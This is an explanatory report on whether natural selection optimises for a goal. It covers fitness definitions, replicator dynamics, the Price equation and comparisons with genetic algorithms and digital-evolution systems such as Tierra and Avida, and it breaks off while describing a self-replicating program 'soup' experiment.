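# Whether evolution optimises for a goal

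## What are natural selection, fitness and optimisation?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population because their bearers leave different numbers of descendants. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea together in 1858, and Darwin set it out at length a year later in *On the Origin of Species*. Biologists often describe selection as optimising organisms for fitness, which roughly means leaving offspring. Another view is that selection has no objective, and that things that copy themselves faster simply come to make up more of the total. The disagreement matters outside biology too, because people who argue about human motives, and lately about artificial intelligence, often assume that evolution was optimising for something.

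### The conditions for selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, in which some wolves have longer legs than others. The longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more cubs, and the cubs tend to have long legs too. Over enough generations, long legs spread through the population.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced the argument to three conditions. Individuals differ in body, physiology and behaviour (variation). Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents who contribute much to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change. In 1978 Lewontin reworded the third condition to require that offspring resemble their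 parents in the traits themselves rather than in reproductive success, and the wolves satisfy both versions.

These conditions are easy to meet. Lewontin points out that inheritance may run through genes, through other material in the cell or through culture. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Selection doesn't even require organisms. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, multiply in a test tube with a copying enzyme and raw materials. Copying errors produced new variants, and one of them resisted a substance that slows copying. In the presence of that substance, the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. At those rates, an hour of unchecked copying would multiply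 the variant about 40,000 times as much as the original. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so a type's fitness depends on its environment.

The three conditions are a useful summary but not an exact law, and philosophers have found cases that they handle badly. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers variation, heredity and fitness differences together to be the core of all such summaries, but he also describes two variants that leave the same number of offspring, one of them in half the time. The faster variant spreads, even though the two have equal numbers of offspring per parent. A population can also meet the conditions without changing. If each of two variants does better when it is the rarer one, selection will hold the population at a fixed mixture.

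### The genetic terms

Six terms from genetics recur throughout the rest of this report. Their definitions here closely follow the *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* (2022), published by the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI).

- A **gene** is the basic unit of inheritance, a stretch of DNA that parents pass to offspring and that carries information for building traits.
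- An **allele** is one of two or more versions of the DNA sequence at a given place in the genome.
- A **genotype** is the particular set of variants that an individual has at one or more such places.
- A **phenotype** is an individual's observable traits, such as height or blood type, which depend on both genotype and environment.
- A **mutation** is a change in an organism's DNA sequence, which offspring can inherit only if it occurs in an egg or sperm cell.
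- **Genetic drift** is random fluctuation in how common an allele is, and it has its strongest effects in small populations.

Even a helpful mutation can die out by chance. In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane considered a single new mutation arising in a population of constant size. Its bearers leave on average a fraction *s* more surviving offspring than everyone else. He found that such a mutation escapes extinction with a probability of about 2*s*, as Smith, Doulcier and colleagues recount in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*. If the advantage is 1 per cent, roughly 98 of every 100 such mutations die out by chance.

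Selection can act on alleles, genotypes or inherited behaviours. We call each of these a *type*, meaning any class of things that copy themselves and pass on their characteristics.

### Fitness

*Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* (Abrams 2012) quotes the biologist Stephen Stearns, who called fitness "something everyone understands but no one can define precisely". Roughly, fitness is the expected rate at which a type or an individual leaves copies or offspring. The first difficulty in defining it precisely is choosing what to count and over what period.

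Suppose a field holds 100 annual plants, 25 tall and 75 short, that reproduce asexually and have offspring of their own type. Each tall plant leaves on average 2 offspring that survive to maturity, and each short plant leaves 1. These numbers are the *absolute fitnesses* of the two types, meaning the expected number of surviving offspring per individual over one full life cycle. The next year, the field holds 50 tall plants and 75 short ones, so the tall share has risen from 25 to 40 per cent.

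*Relative fitness* compares a type with the rest of the population. The mean fitness of the field is the average of the two absolute fitnesses, weighted by how common each type is: 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25. Dividing by that mean gives the tall type a relative fitness of 1.6 and the short type one of 0.8. A type's share in the next generation is its present share times its relative fitness:

new share = old share × (fitness of the type ÷ mean fitness)

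For the tall plants this is 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.40, as the count of plants already showed.

Now suppose a drought cuts the absolute fitnesses to 0.8 and 0.4. The field shrinks from 100 plants to 50, but 20 of them, again 40 per cent, are tall. Relative fitness determines the make-up of the population and absolute fitness determines its size, so a type can spread through a population that is dying out. Models that use only relative fitness set the population's size independently of fitness, so no fall in fitness can make the population shrink. Smith and colleagues count this as a real limitation of such models.

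Fitness can also be measured either per generation or per unit of time. Suppose an organism gives birth at a rate of 0.2 per day and dies at a rate of 0.1 per day. It lives ten days on average and leaves 2 offspring, so its absolute fitness per generation is 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2, while its line grows at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per day. If both rates double, the organism still leaves 2 offspring in a lifetime, but its line grows at 0.2 per day. Godfrey-Smith's quick and slow variants differ in this way, and the daily growth rate predicts which of them will spread.

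Averages can also mislead, because two types with the same average number of offspring can grow at different rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, which works for annual plants. One type leaves 2 offspring every year. Another leaves 1 in odd years and 3 in even years, which also averages 2. After ten years, a single founder of the steady type has 1,024 descendants, and a founder of the fluctuating type has 243. (The entry prints 512 for the steady type, which is only nine doublings.) Growth multiplies from year to year, so a bad year reduces a line's growth more than an equally good year increases it. Anyone who claims that evolution maximises fitness therefore needs to say which quantity they mean.

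Fitness can also describe either a type or an individual. In the field of plants, the tall type has a fitness of 2, but a particular tall plant that a cow eats in May leaves no offspring. Abrams separates type fitness from individual fitness, and then distinguishes two kinds of individual fitness. The first is the number of offspring an individual actually leaves over its life, which researchers can measure and which may differ even between clones that experienced different weather. The second is the number it was likely to leave. Many philosophers treat this second kind as a disposition, like fragility, so a fit organism can be unlucky and never breed, just as a fragile glass may never break.

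Abrams argues that natural selection fundamentally concerns differences in type fitness. The plant example makes this plausible, since a tall plant's offspring inherit its height but not its luck with cows. Whether these differences cause evolutionary change or only measure it is a separate dispute.

### Optimisation

To optimise is to search a set of options for the best one by some standard. An optimisation procedure has a set of options, an *objective function* that assigns each option a number to maximise or minimise, and a rule for moving from the current option toward a better one.

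A gardener with 20 metres of fencing wants to enclose the largest rectangular bed she can. If the bed is *w* metres wide, it must be 10 − *w* metres long. The options are the possible widths, say in whole metres from 1 to 9. The objective function is the area, *w* × (10 − *w*). Her rule can be to try the widths one metre narrower and one metre wider, move to whichever gives the larger area, and stop when neither improves on the current width. Starting from a width of 2 metres, she gets areas of 16, 21, 24 and 25 square metres, and stops at a width of 5 metres because widths of 4 and 6 metres both give only 24.

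The options and the objective alone determine that the best width is 5, and the rule is only a way of finding it. A rule can fail to find the best option. This one examines only neighbouring options, so if the area had several peaks, it might stop at a low one. The best width also depends on which options are available, so it would change with 40 metres of fencing, even with the same objective.

### Four meanings of the claim

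Statements that evolution optimises fitness are easy to find in textbooks. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* quotes one textbook that lists "natural selection maximizes some measure of fitness" among its working assumptions. It contrasts this with the view of the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, who considers a naive description of evolution as a process that tends to increase fitness "misleading in general". One difficulty is that the claim that evolution optimises fitness can mean at least four different things.

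**Something intends the result.** A pigeon breeder who wants birds with broader tails lets only the broadest-tailed birds in her loft mate. She does this because she has in mind a bird that doesn't exist yet. She may keep a plain bird for a year because she expects good chicks from it. Darwin compared nature's selection with the breeder's, and Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, observes that popular culture often portrays evolution as a "mother nature" who chooses the best traits and discards the worst. Taken literally, this reading requires something that represents the outcome in advance and acts to bring it about.

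**A procedure uses an objective.** The gardener could have a computer program do her search. The program would have no wishes about flower beds, but at each step it would calculate the area and use the result to choose its next move. Without the line of code that calculates the area, the search could not continue. If that line calculated the length of the diagonal instead, the same program would look for a different bed. Evolution optimises in this sense if something in nature plays the same role as that line.

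**Some quantity always rises.** Someone who says that evolution optimises may mean only that mean fitness, or some other quantity, rises whenever selection acts. Similarly, if a ball rolls down a hillside through long grass, too slowly for its momentum to carry it up any bump, its depth below the starting point never decreases. Anyone who knows this can predict a good deal about the ball's path, although only gravity, friction and the shape of the ground are at work. Birch distinguishes two claims that people confuse: that selection always moves a population toward greater mean fitness, and that a population reaches a stable equilibrium exactly where its mean fitness is at a maximum. The first could be true without the second, just as a ball that only descends can still come to rest against a tussock halfway down.

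**The organisms behave as if they were maximising.** This reading is about the products of evolution and leaves open what the process is like. An old-fashioned wall thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it cools and closes the heating circuit. A visitor can correctly predict what the thermostat will do by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees, even though it has no wants. The prediction fails if someone holds a candle under the strip, because the heating then stays off while the room goes cold. Behavioural ecologists often treat animals similarly. They ask which feasible strategy would give an individual the highest fitness (or *inclusive fitness*, which also counts its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness), and they expect the animal to follow it. As Birch stresses, the analogy does not assume that the animal reasons about anything.

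Describing natural selection as an agent sounds similar to describing organisms as agents, and people confuse the two. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes them in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews highlights his conclusion that one can be true without the other.

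## How does replicator dynamics describe selection?

Replicator dynamics is a family of equations that track how the shares of different types change when each type multiplies at its own rate. The field of tall and short plants illustrated the simplest of them. These equations bear on whether evolution has an objective because they follow from each type's growth and division by the total, without assuming that selection has a goal.

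### From numbers to shares

Suppose a population contains several types, and in each generation type *i* multiplies by a factor fᵢ, its fitness. If there are nᵢ individuals of type *i* now, there will be fᵢnᵢ in the next generation. This calculation doesn't include any other type.

The type's share, xᵢ, is its number divided by the size of the whole population, N. The next generation will number f̄N, because the mean fitness f̄ is the average number of offspring per individual. The new share, xᵢ′, is therefore fᵢnᵢ divided by f̄N. Since nᵢ/N is the old share, this comes to

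xᵢ′ = xᵢ fᵢ / f̄

Take two types with fitnesses of 3 and 4, and start with one individual of each.

| Generation | Slower type | Faster type | Share of the faster type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 57.1% |
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 64.0% |
| 3 | 27 | 64 | 70.3% |
| 4 | 81 | 256 | 76.0% |
| 5 | 243 | 1,024 | 80.8% |
| 6 | 729 | 4,096 | 84.9% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 16,384 | 88.2% |

After seven generations, the faster type makes up almost 90 per cent of the population. The slower type has also grown, from one individual to 2,187, and its share has fallen only because the faster type has grown more. Each generation multiplies the ratio of fast to slow by 4/3, so seven generations multiply it by about 7.5.

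Many organisms, bacteria among them, reproduce at all times rather than in separate generations. The mathematician John Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives the equation for this case. Each type's numbers now grow at a rate of fᵢnᵢ, where fᵢ is births minus deaths per individual per unit of time, and the whole population grows at a rate of f̄N. A share is a fraction, so it rises when the top grows and falls when the bottom grows. The rule from calculus for differentiating a fraction gives

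dxᵢ/dt = fᵢnᵢ/N − (nᵢ/N) × (f̄N/N) = xᵢfᵢ − xᵢf̄ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

This is the replicator equation. A type's share grows when its fitness exceeds the mean, and shrinks when its fitness falls short of it.

The two versions measure fitness differently. If we used 3 and 4 as growth rates in the continuous equation, the faster type would reach 99.9 per cent after seven units of time. The rates that correspond to tripling and quadrupling once per generation are the natural logarithms of 3 and 4, about 1.10 and 1.39. With those rates, the continuous equation also gives 88 per cent.

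The derivation doesn't require fitness to stay constant. A type's growth rate may depend on how common each type is, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Baez points out that any rule that sets each type's growth from the current populations fits the equation, as long as every type is present and we define a type's fitness as its growth divided by its population.

The replicator equation is so general that it also fits cases without selection. Suppose that ten sterile pigeons fly into a town every year and stay. When the town has 50 of them, their "fitness" is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2 per year, and the equation correctly describes their changing share of the town's birds, even though none of them has reproduced. Whether a case involves selection therefore depends on facts about copying and inheritance, such as those in Lewontin's conditions, and not on whether the equation fits.

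### What the mean fitness does in the equation

The two columns of numbers in the table come from repeated multiplication by 3 and by 4, without any use of the mean. The mean appears only when we turn the numbers into shares. *A Survey of Replicator Equations* (Sigmund, 1984) gives it this same role of keeping the shares adding up to one. So although the expression fᵢ − f̄ looks like a comparison, nothing measures each type against the average or rewards the ones above it.

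Sigmund's survey also includes a case in which the mean fitness corresponds to a physical quantity. The chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster modelled strands of RNA or DNA copying themselves in a well-stirred tank, with an outflow adjusted to keep the total concentration constant. The rate of outflow then equals the mean fitness. The outflow removes the same fraction of every kind of strand, so it favours none. Without it, and with the same copying rates, strands would accumulate in the tank, but their shares would change exactly as before.

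A population can grow without any step that scores its types, compares them or chooses between them. A bacterium divides without calculating how fast its neighbours are dividing, whereas the gardener's program had to calculate areas before it could move.

The replicator equation can also describe a process that does involve comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a result from Schlag (1998) about people who imitate each other. Each person picks someone at random and compares their latest payoffs. If the other person did better, the first adopts that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The shares of the strategies then follow the replicator equation, although every change involves a comparison. The derivation from growth shows that a population can follow the equation without anything comparing the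 types. But because the equation fits both the imitators and the bacteria, we have to know the underlying process to tell whether a comparison takes place.

### Where the equation came from

Population geneticists used equations of this kind long before they were called replicator dynamics. Sigmund traces the first systematic study to R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, who worked out how selection changes allele frequencies. He dates the continuous version to the 1930s.

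The general form came out of research on animal conflict. In the early 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith applied game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to contests between animals. He looked for strategies that would resist invasion by a few mutants that behaved differently. This approach identified stable states but didn't describe how a population would reach them. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker supplied an equation for that process in 1978. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) credits Schuster and Sigmund with naming it in 1983. The name comes from Richard Dawkins's word "replicator", which covers anything that produces copies of itself and comes in variants that may differ in how many copies they leave.

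By then, as Sigmund observes, researchers in genetics, ecology, the chemistry of early life and animal behaviour had independently arrived at the same mathematics. The replicators need not be alive. Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, suggest restaurants as an example, with chains as the types.

### What the equation leaves out

The replicator equation multiplies each type's existing share, so a type that starts at zero stays at zero. Even if a type with a fitness of 5 would outgrow both types in the table, the equation cannot introduce it. As Baez and Pollard note, the equation therefore cannot represent mutation or any other source of new types.

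Replicator dynamics also leaves out genetic drift. Hofbauer and Sigmund assume either an infinitely large population or an average over many populations, so chance has no effect on the result. In the discrete version, a mutant with a 1 per cent advantage always spreads. If it starts as one individual in a million, its type makes up half the population after about 1,400 generations. In a real population, as Haldane's calculation showed, chance eliminates nearly all such mutants.

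Sexual reproduction causes a further difficulty because a parent passes on only half of its DNA, and recombination, the exchange of stretches of DNA between paired chromosomes, separates alleles that were together in the parent. An unusually fit combination of alleles may therefore leave many offspring but few copies of itself. Sigmund finds that the equation can still describe the alleles at a single place in the genome when mating is random and genotypes differ only in survival. It fails to describe recombination between several places, and usually fails when the number of offspring depends on which two genotypes mate.

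Models of animal behaviour often avoid the problem by assuming asexual reproduction. Sigmund admits that this seems unnatural, but he cites work showing that in many important examples the model's main features remain when sexual reproduction is added. He also argues that a detailed genetic model would require a lot of guesswork, since biologists knew so little about the genetics of behaviour.

Mutation is easier to restore. The textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* gives the *replicator-mutator equation*:

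dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ Qⱼᵢ − xᵢ f̄

Here Qⱼᵢ is the probability that a parent of type *j* produces an offspring of type *i*, and Σⱼ adds up the contributions from all parent types. If every offspring matches its parent, only parents of type *i* produce offspring of type *i*, and the formula becomes the ordinary replicator equation.

If the two types have fitnesses of 3 and 4, as before, but one in ten offspring of the faster type is of the slower type, the faster type produces only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 of its own kind per individual. Its share stops changing when the mean fitness is also 3.6, which happens when it makes up 60 per cent of the population. Without mutation, its share would have approached 100 per cent. The faster type still has the higher fitness, but mutation keeps the slower type in the population.

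This equation can introduce a type that is currently absent if an existing type can produce it. The modeller still has to list the possible types in advance and assign each a fitness.

### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found an equation that covers a much wider range of cases. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, began with changes in gene frequency, and he later extended the result to any property that we can express as a number. The full version is

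w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Suppose we want to know how the average height of a group of plants changes from one generation to the next. Each plant has a height *z* and leaves *w* descendants. A bar marks an average, so w̄ is the average number of descendants, and Δz̄ is the change in average height. For each plant, Δz is the average height of its descendants minus its own height.

Cov(w, z) represents selection. It is the *covariance* of descendants and height, which is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive if taller plants tend to leave more descendants, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. E(w Δz) is the average of w × Δz across the parents. It represents differences between parents and offspring, whatever causes them, and gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

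Suppose half the plants are 10 centimetres tall and leave 3 offspring each, while the other half are 12 centimetres tall and leave 4. The soil is getting poorer, so every offspring grows 1 centimetre shorter than its parent. The covariance between height and number of offspring is 39 − 3.5 × 11 = 0.5, and dividing by the average of 3.5 offspring gives a gain of 0.14 centimetres from selection. The poorer soil takes away 1 centimetre, so average height falls by 0.86 centimetres, from 11 to 10.14, even though selection favours tall plants.

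The equation holds because it only rearranges the calculation of an average. We find the new average height by adding up the heights of all the descendants and dividing by their number, which gives E(w(z + Δz)) ÷ w̄. Subtracting the old average and multiplying by w̄ leaves E(wz) − w̄z̄, which is by definition the covariance of w and z, plus E(w Δz). We haven't assumed anything about genes, sex or population size. We only need to trace each later item to an earlier one and measure the property in both, and at least one earlier item must have descendants.

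The discrete replicator rule is a special case. Let *z* be 1 for the faster type in the table and 0 for the slower type, so that the average of *z* is the faster type's share. With perfect copying, Δz is zero. The covariance at the start is 0.5 × 4 − 3.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing by 3.5 gives 0.071, so the share rises from 50 to 57.1 per cent. *Replicator equations and the principle of minimal production of information* (2009) gives a continuous version, in which the average of a property changes by the covariance of growth rate with that property, plus the average change within individuals.

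Price intended the idea to apply beyond biology. In *The Nature of Selection*, an essay written in about 1971 and published after his death, Price (1995) hoped that a general concept of selection would help a future "selection theory" as much as Ralph Hartley's concept of information had helped communication theory.

The Price equation also works for a bookshelf. A reader owns four novels of 100, 200, 300 and 400 pages and gives away the two shortest. If *w* is 1 for a novel she keeps and 0 for one she gives away, the covariance between *w* and length is 50 and the average of *w* is 0.5. The average length therefore rises by 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100 pages, from 250 to 350. If damp had ruined the two shortest novels instead, every number would be the same, so the fact that the equation describes a process is no evidence for or against someone having chosen the outcome.

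Critics have complained that an equation so general explains very little. Frank (2012), in a review of work on the equation, quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". They're right that an equation true by definition can't predict anything without further information. We can work out next year's average height only if we already know, or can estimate, how many offspring each plant will leave and how tall they will be. Frank defends the equation as a way to separate selection from other causes of change. Without that separation, someone who measured only the average height of the plants on poor soil might wrongly conclude that selection favoured short plants.

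Even this separation is limited, because *w* in the examples above counts the descendants that individuals actually leave, so the covariance includes luck. If a cow happens to eat mostly tall plants one May, the covariance will fall, although the tall type may be no less fit when fitness means expected offspring.

### The argument that evolution is "just statistics"

People who deny that evolution has a goal sometimes put the point by calling it "just statistics". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

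1. Some things make copies of themselves, and the copies tend to share their characteristics.
2. Types with different characteristics multiply at different rates, because of how they and their surroundings work.
3. A type that multiplies faster than the average makes up a growing share of the total.
4. Neither the copying, nor the differences in rate, nor the change in shares requires anything that foresees the outcome or acts to bring it about.
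5. Selection can therefore happen without any intention.

Spiegelman's experiments with RNA support the claims about copying and rates. The claim about shares follows from arithmetic, as the derivation of the replicator equation shows.

"Just statistics" is a slightly misleading label, though. Arithmetic explains why a type with a fitness of 4 outgrows one with a fitness of 3, but not why the fitnesses are 3 and 4. A biologist studying wolves would need to consider legs, speed and prey to explain why long legs spread, rather than only describe their spread.

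Intentions sometimes do set the rates, which a critic might raise against the fourth premise. Broad-tailed pigeons multiply faster in a breeder's loft because she wants broad tails, and the replicator equation can describe them as well as it describes bacteria. But the conclusion is only that selection doesn't *need* an intention, so it still holds. To show that no intention is at work among wild wolves, we have to look at the wolves. If running speed and hunger fully account for the difference in surviving cubs, a chooser would add nothing to the explanation.

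The argument also leaves open whether selection maximises some quantity. One candidate is mean fitness. *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov, 2017) shows that it always rises under some replicator equations but not under others. *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information* (Frank, 2009) argues that selection maximises the information about the environment that a population captures. Others compare selection to learning, because the discrete replicator rule has the same form as Bayes's rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Each proposal needs to be assessed mathematically on its own, and the absence of a goal-setter doesn't count against any of them.

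## How does an evolutionary algorithm differ from natural selection?

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that scores candidate solutions with a given function and breeds new candidates from the better ones. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, describe one that produced radio antennas for NASA's ST5 spacecraft. It generated and tested thousands of designs, many with shapes an expert would have been unlikely to draw, and one of the antennas flew in space. A search like this has an objective function because a programmer wrote one into it. Comparing it with natural selection should therefore show what natural selection would need in order to have one too.

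### A genetic algorithm, step by step

The best-known kind of evolutionary algorithm is the genetic algorithm. Its programmer first decides how to *encode* the candidates, usually as strings of symbols. For an antenna, each string might list the lengths and angles of the wires. A simpler problem is to find the string of four binary digits with the most ones. The answer is 1111, but the program has to search for it. Suppose it starts with four random strings, 0001, 0110, 1011 and 0000.

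The program *scores* each string with a function the programmer supplies. Here the function counts ones, so the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 0, which add up to 6.

Next, the program *selects* parents. The code in *Overview of Genetic Algorithms* uses a common method that works like a roulette wheel, with each string's slice proportional to its score. Each spin picks 0001 with a probability of 1/6, 0110 with 2/6 and 1011 with 3/6, and never picks 0000. These probabilities follow the discrete replicator rule, with score in place of fitness. For 1011, multiplying its old share of 1/4 by its score of 3 and dividing by the mean score of 1.5 gives 1/2. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) treats selection in proportion to score as equivalent to natural selection in the models of population genetics.

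Suppose four spins pick 0110, 1011, 1011 again and 0001. The program *recombines* them in pairs, cutting both strings at the same point and swapping the ends. Cutting 0110 and 1011 in the middle gives 0111 and 1010. Cutting 1011 and 0001 in the middle gives 1001 and 0011. The program then *mutates* the offspring by flipping each digit with a small probability. If only the first digit of 0111 flips, it becomes 1111, and the average score has risen from 1.5 to 2.5 in one round.

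The program repeats these steps until it meets a stopping condition, such as a perfect score or a maximum number of rounds. In the toy problem it can stop now. In real problems the programmer often doesn't know the highest possible score, so Eiben and Smith call evolutionary algorithms "approximizers" rather than optimisers.

### Changing the objective

Now suppose the programmer edits the scoring function so that it counts zeros, and starts again with the same four strings.

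| String | Ones | Chance per spin | Zeros | Chance per spin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | 1 | 1/6 | 3 | 3/10 |
| 0110 | 2 | 2/6 | 2 | 2/10 |
| 1011 | 3 | 3/6 | 1 | 1/10 |
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4/10 |

The string 0000 had no chance of becoming a parent, but now it has the best chance. Over many rounds, the population will move toward 0000 instead of 1111. The programmer hasn't changed the wheel, the cutting or the mutation. As Eiben and Smith explain, only the scoring function and the translation from string to candidate depend on the problem, so engineers can reuse the rest for antennas, timetables or anything else they can encode.

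Because the scoring function is a separate part, it can also differ from what the programmer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many such cases. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The high scorers were tall, rigid creatures that fell over. In another case, researchers used an evolutionary program to repair faulty sorting software, and tested whether the numbers in its output were in order. The winning version always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. The programmers didn't want these results, but anyone could find the objective that produced them by reading the scoring code.

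### A part-by-part comparison

The following table draws on a comparison by Eiben and Smith, with added rows for whether fitness stays fixed, what happens to the best individuals and what ends the process.

| | Typical evolutionary algorithm | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Where fitness comes from | A function supplied in advance | Everything that affects survival and reproduction |
| When someone can know it | Before reproduction, which depends on it | Usually afterwards, from counts of offspring |
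| Whether it stays fixed | Usually | Often not |
| What sets population size | The program, which usually keeps it constant | Births and deaths |
| Whether the best are safe | Often | No |
| What ends the process | A target score or a time limit | Only extinction |

The most important difference is where fitness comes from. The toy program needs the scores before it can spin its wheel. Wolves breed without being scored, and a biologist who wants to know the fitness of the long-legged type counts the cubs later. Frank and Fox describe how a biologist can also infer a gene's fitness from the change in its frequency between two points in time.

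In an evolutionary algorithm, the program's score determines which strings breed. A biologist who knows enough about legs and prey might predict the fitness of long-legged wolves in advance, but the prediction would not affect which wolves breed.

Most evolutionary algorithms use a fixed scoring function, as *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) points out. If the function counts the 1s in a string, 1011 scores 3 whatever the other strings are. In nature, a moth's colour may hide it well while the colour is rare, but less well once the colour is common and birds have learned to look for it.

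A subtler difference is that the algorithm's scores affect only the make-up of the population, not its size. If the programmer doubled every score, the slices of the wheel would stay the same, and four strings would still replace four strings. The drought in the earlier example changed the make-up of the plant population and also left fewer plants in the field.

Many programs also copy their best candidate unchanged into the next round, so that bad luck can't eliminate it. Natural selection has no such safeguard, which is why most of Haldane's helpful mutations die out. Otwinowski and LaMont consider such losses a waste of computing effort and prefer programs that select without randomness.

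Several of these differences are only programming conventions. A programmer could let the population size vary, allow the best candidate to be lost, or run the program indefinitely. Cases between a genetic algorithm and wild wolves show which differences are more than conventions.

### Selective breeding

Choi, Clark and Douglas, in *Artificial Selection, Natural Selection, and Biological Fitness*, define artificial selection as the intentional breeding of organisms to enhance desirable traits. A pigeon breeder who wants broad tails has an objective, and she could switch to narrow tails next year, much as the programmer switched from ones to zeros. But the pigeons reproduce, pass on their genes and mutate without her help. *Evolution of Things* (2011) makes the same distinction for bacteria that an experimenter breeds for a medical or chemical task. The bacteria already reproduce, so the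 experimenter only has to add evaluation and selection.

Breeders also have less control over inheritance than programmers do. Suppose the tails in the loft average 12 centimetres across, and the breeder mates only birds whose tails average 14. Some of those birds have broad tails because of their genes, and others because they ate well as chicks. The *breeder's equation*, which Varsity Tutors' *College Biology* explains, is

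R = h² × S

Here S is the parents' advantage over the flock, R is the gain in the next generation, and h², the *heritability*, is the fraction of the variation in tail width due to genetic effects that parents reliably pass on. If the heritability is 0.4, the chicks will average 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 12.8 centimetres. In the toy program, by contrast, recombination moved 1s between strings without losing any, so before mutation the offspring had exactly the same average as their parents.

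In selective breeding, the objective belongs to the breeder and guides a process that can run without it. Natural selection continues in a pigeon loft whatever the breeder prefers, since a pigeon whose tail is too broad for it to mate leaves no chicks. If the breeder retires and opens the doors, her objective stops affecting the birds, but they keep breeding and some types still leave more offspring than others. If a programmer deletes a genetic algorithm's scoring function, however, the algorithm stops when it next has to select parents.

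### Candidates that play against each other

A program doesn't need a fixed ranking of candidates. In *Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell (1995) gives the example of a genetic algorithm that looks for good strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 point each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. A programmer could let ten candidates all play one another and use each one's total points as its score.

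If nine players cooperate and one defects, the defector scores 9 × 5 = 45, and each cooperator scores 8 × 3 = 24. If nine defect and one cooperates, each defector scores only 8 × 1 + 5 = 13. Defecting earns less than a third as many points in the second case because most of the other players also defect. Selection in this program is therefore frequency-dependent, so frequency dependence cannot be what separates natural selection from evolutionary algorithms. The rule for awarding points is the same in both cases, though, and the program must still calculate the totals before it can choose parents.

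### Programs that copy themselves

In some digital worlds, programs reproduce by copying their own code. In an early one called Tierra, the ecologist Tom Ray wrote a short program that copied itself and let its descendants compete for memory and processor time. Some copies contained mutations, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how the descendants came to include parasites and programs that helped each other. Ray didn't score the programs. Those that made more copies of themselves had more descendants. Lehman and colleagues therefore class systems like this as digital natural selection, and compare algorithms with a scoring function to horse breeding.

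Avida, created in 1993 by Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown, combines features of natural selection and an evolutionary algorithm. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes how it works. Its programs copy themselves, but researchers can give them extra processor time for performing chosen tasks, such as adding two numbers, and the extra time lets them copy themselves faster. Changing the list of rewarded tasks changes what evolves, so the rewards resemble a scoring function.

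Unlike the score in the toy program, Avida's rewards are optional. *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution* compares a world that could reward 78 different operations with one that rewarded none. In the world without rewards, no genes evolved beyond those for replication, but selection continued because programs still differed in how quickly they copied themselves. Even a fast copier could be replaced by chance because, according to *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, each newborn in a full Avida world takes the place of a randomly chosen program.

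One of Ofria's experiments, which Lehman and colleagues retell, shows how a score can differ from fitness. He wanted to stop mutations from making his programs copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs now stopped copying when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to copy at all, and then copied quickly in the main environment. Ofria's test was one of the conditions that a type had to survive, but the copying rate it measured was not the type's fitness.

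Tierra and Avida both begin with a self-copying program that a person wrote, but the main experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with a digital "soup" of 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. The computer treated every string as a program in a tiny language with ten instructions, including ones that change a byte or copy it elsewhere. In each round it paired strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a single program, cut it in half and returned both halves to the soup. Instructions and data shared the same strings, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner. The only other changes came from a low rate of random mutation, and nothing scored the strings.

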